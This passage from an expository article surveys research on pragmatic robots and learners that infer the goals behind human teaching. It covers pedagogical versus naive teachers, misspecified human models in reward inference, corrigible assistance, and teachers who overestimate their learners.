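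One explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The model of ordinary play was a better fit than the teaching model for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% followed the teaching model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

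Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict people's actions better and yet be a worse basis for inferring their goals. A blend of the playing and teaching models predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend was no better at inferring the colours.

An example with nine demonstrations, three of them ambiguous, proves this. One of the ambiguous demonstrations came from goal 1 and two came from goal 2. The first model makes the whole set four times as probable as the second model does, but it treats an ambiguous demonstration as no evidence for either goal. The second model exaggerates how often goal 2 produces ambiguous demonstrations, and so gives goal 2 the correct probability of 2/3 after an ambiguous demonstration. The example works because the learner also has the wrong prior, which makes the goals equally likely although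 six of the nine demonstrations came from goal 2. With the right prior, the first model would also give 2/3 and would be the better model to use.

Errors in the model of the person can have large or small effects. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small, carefully constructed biases in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst available option and infers the opposite of what the person wants. Other mistakes about the options do less harm, so a designer can err towards those.

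Pragmatic reasoning has also worked with real people. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), programs followed people's directions up to 10% more accurately in most of the tested domains when they reasoned about the speaker. For example, one program stopped before reaching a sofa because a speaker who wanted it to go that far would have described the route differently. Human observers in Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* learned more when they believed someone was showing them a task, and also when someone really was. The larger analysis described earlier found no clear sign that the belief helped less when it was false.

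### Learners that allow for both kinds of teacher

A learner can assign a probability q to the teacher being pedagogical instead of committing to either assumption. In the blocks example with a prior of 0.7, it then expects a teacher with goal A to give demonstration 1 with probability 0.5 − 0.15q. After seeing demonstration 1, it picks B if q is above 0.48 and A if q is lower. This is the same threshold at which pragmatism starts to help.

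Estimating q takes time. If the learner sees demonstration 2 and later finds out that the goal was A, the odds that the teacher is pedagogical rather than naive rise by a factor of only 1.3. Five such demonstrations in a row would raise q from 0.5 to 0.79. The learner can't learn anything about the teacher from demonstrations of B, because there is only one way to achieve B.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, studied a similar uncertainty about advice. A guide helps someone choose mushrooms, either by recommending one mushroom or by saying what a feature such as spots is worth. A guide thinking only of the current patch tends to recommend a mushroom, while one thinking of later patches tends to describe a feature. In simulations, a listener that assumed the guide was thinking further ahead than the guide really was drew conclusions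 that were too broad, and did worse than a literal listener. A listener that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) tested these listeners on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people. The table gives the average reward each listener would earn in later patches.

| What the listener assumed about the guide | Average reward |
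|---|---|
| Nothing (literal listener) | 0.79 |
| Thinking only of the present patch | 0.83 |
| Thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| The true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Unknown, so inferred from the advice | 0.94 |

The listener that inferred the guide's aim did slightly better than the one that knew how many patches the guide had to consider, because people did not follow the theory exactly. Both listeners with a fixed assumption beat the literal one, unlike the pragmatic robot in the tile game. One likely reason is that the form of the advice reveals what the guide is thinking of, whereas a detour over coloured tiles could be deliberate or careless.

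### Judging the teacher

Some teachers want to inform but do not know enough, and others know plenty but make little effort. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, modelled how an observer might judge this. A teacher who knows a set of functions f of some device chooses demonstrations d with probability

P(d | f, α) ∝ exp(α × U(d) − C(d))

U(d) is how useful the demonstrations are to the learner, and C(d) is the number of demonstrations. The exponent α again sets how strongly the teacher favours informative signals, but here the observer infers α by Bayes' rule, as a measure of the teacher's quality, instead of assuming a value.

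The researchers showed 1,024 adults one of 15 versions of a cartoon about a device that could tell the time, report the weather, say hello and beep. They rated the teacher higher for showing more functions and more useful ones. If two teachers showed the same two functions, the one who knew no other functions got the higher rating. With two fitted parameters, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings.

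Bass and colleagues also cite evidence that six- and seven-year-olds rate a teacher lower for showing only one function of a toy that has several. Six-year-olds explore a toy more broadly if the teacher has left things out before, which partly protects them from the narrowing effect of teaching. But the adults and children who judged these teachers knew what the toy could do, whereas a pupil usually discovers an omission later, if at all.

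Children may also notice when a teacher has stopped paying attention. In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) asked children aged three to seven which of two teachers was not really thinking about the students. One teacher gave every student the same comment, and the other varied them. Children who were better at reasoning about other people's minds were better at spotting the repetitive teacher, even when the researchers controlled for age. An online toy task in the same study did not reproduce the expected effect of deliberate teaching on exploration.

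### Is a pragmatic robot easier to steer?

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. They did not test this with people who ignore the robot, but the result is easy to calculate in their block game.

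Suppose again that the robot gives the low shape a prior probability of 0.2, so the literal robot completes the tall shape whatever the person does. A pragmatic robot that assumes a perfectly rational teacher builds the low shape after a side placement and the tall shape after a top placement. But a naive person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time.

| Who is playing | Success with the literal robot | Success with the pragmatic robot |
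|---|---|---|
| Naive people who want the low shape | 0% | 100% |
| Naive people who want the tall shape | 100% | 50% |
| Naive people, 20% of whom want the low shape | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogical people, 20% of whom want the low shape | 80% | 100% |

On average, naive people do better with the literal robot, as the objection says. The pragmatic robot is also overconfident with them, becoming certain of the low shape after a side placement when the correct probability is 1/3. The reply changes the criterion from how often people actually get what they want to whether they could get it if they knew which block to place first, so it does not refute the objection.

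The second criterion matters for two reasons. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can start with the top block next time, but no move works with the literal robot for a person who wants the low shape. The pragmatic robot also copes better with a mistaken prior. If a fraction f of naive people want the low shape, the literal robot succeeds with 1 − f of them and the pragmatic robot with (1 + f) / 2, which is higher whenever f is above 1/3. A designer who doubts the robot's prior more than its model of people therefore has a reason to prefer the pragmatic robot.

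### Why the 2022 experiments do not settle the dispute

Even with a naive teacher, the pragmatic learner of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues identified 61% of goals when demonstrations were scarce, compared with 31% for the literal learner. The pragmatic learner had practised inferring its own goals, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe as "different from detecting if the teacher is pedagogical or not". It never assumed that its teacher was pedagogical, so the result is not clear evidence against Milli and Dragan.

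The theorem also compares the pragmatic learner with a literal learner that already responds as well as possible to a naive teacher. With so few demonstrations, the literal learner's policy was still poor, so extra training could improve it without contradicting the theorem. With many demonstrations, the pragmatic learner's lead in identifying a naive teacher's goals shrank to less than a point.

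The learners also started with equal priors on all 35 goals, but in the blocks example the pragmatic learner changed its guess only when the priors were unequal. A direct test would pair a naive teacher with a learner that explicitly expects a pedagogical teacher, and would make some goals more common than others.

### Teachers that expect too much

A teacher can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the learner. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, told 20 people that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it. These teachers chose examples for learners who knew nothing about the machine. They gave 8.2 examples on average and rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners then made at most one mistake when predicting what the machine would do. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, or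 that the letters had to spell an English word.

The examples were reasonable for a learner with few ideas about how the machine might work. A simulated learner that considered 30 simple rules learned the right one from 15 of the 20 teachers. One that considered 120 rules, such as "B with either C or E", learned it from only five teachers. The teachers had apparently ruled out the mistakes they could imagine but not the ones their learners made. Learners did better with the same examples if they had first seen how two similar machines worked.

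Demonstration 2 in the blocks example has the same weakness. It is clear to a learner that considers only goals A and B, but it also separates the green block from the red one. A learner that thought separating them might be the goal could not be sure what the teacher meant.

Teachers may also say too little because they trust the learner to fill in the rest. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated speakers who picked out one of five pictures by naming its colour, its shape or both. One speaker expected a literal listener, and the other expected a pragmatic one and so used fewer words. The literal listener was right 85.5% of the time with the first speaker and 80.5% with the second. Even the pragmatic listener did better with the first speaker, at 85.6% compared with 81.2%. Neither listener had learned the words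 perfectly, so both benefited from hearing more of them. Both also learned the language better from the more explicit speaker.

People sometimes teach robots that are not learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) analysed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these, the robot's gaze and scripted reactions convinced people that it was learning, so they exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing, but this did not change what the robot did later.

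### Habits that only partners understand

Two partners can also develop signals that nobody else understands. The pair who settled on "scary rodent" for one of their baskets would probably have baffled anyone who joined them in the last round.

The pragmatic learner in the instruction experiment of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues faces this risk because it adjusts its wording to one teacher's feedback. Suppose it has learned to take "red next to blue" as a request for the two plain blocks, and then meets a teacher who uses the phrase only for the red and striped blocks. It guesses the wrong goal. If it checks its guess by repeating the phrase, the new teacher hears the intended goal and approves, and the learner then practises the wrong one. The misunderstanding becomes apparent only when the teacher wants the two plain blocks and the learner replies with the same phrase.

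According to research cited by Naszádi and colleagues, people track how sophisticated a partner is and adjust both what they say and how they interpret the replies. An artificial learner could do something similar by keeping a separate instruction policy for each teacher and starting with the literal one when a teacher is new.
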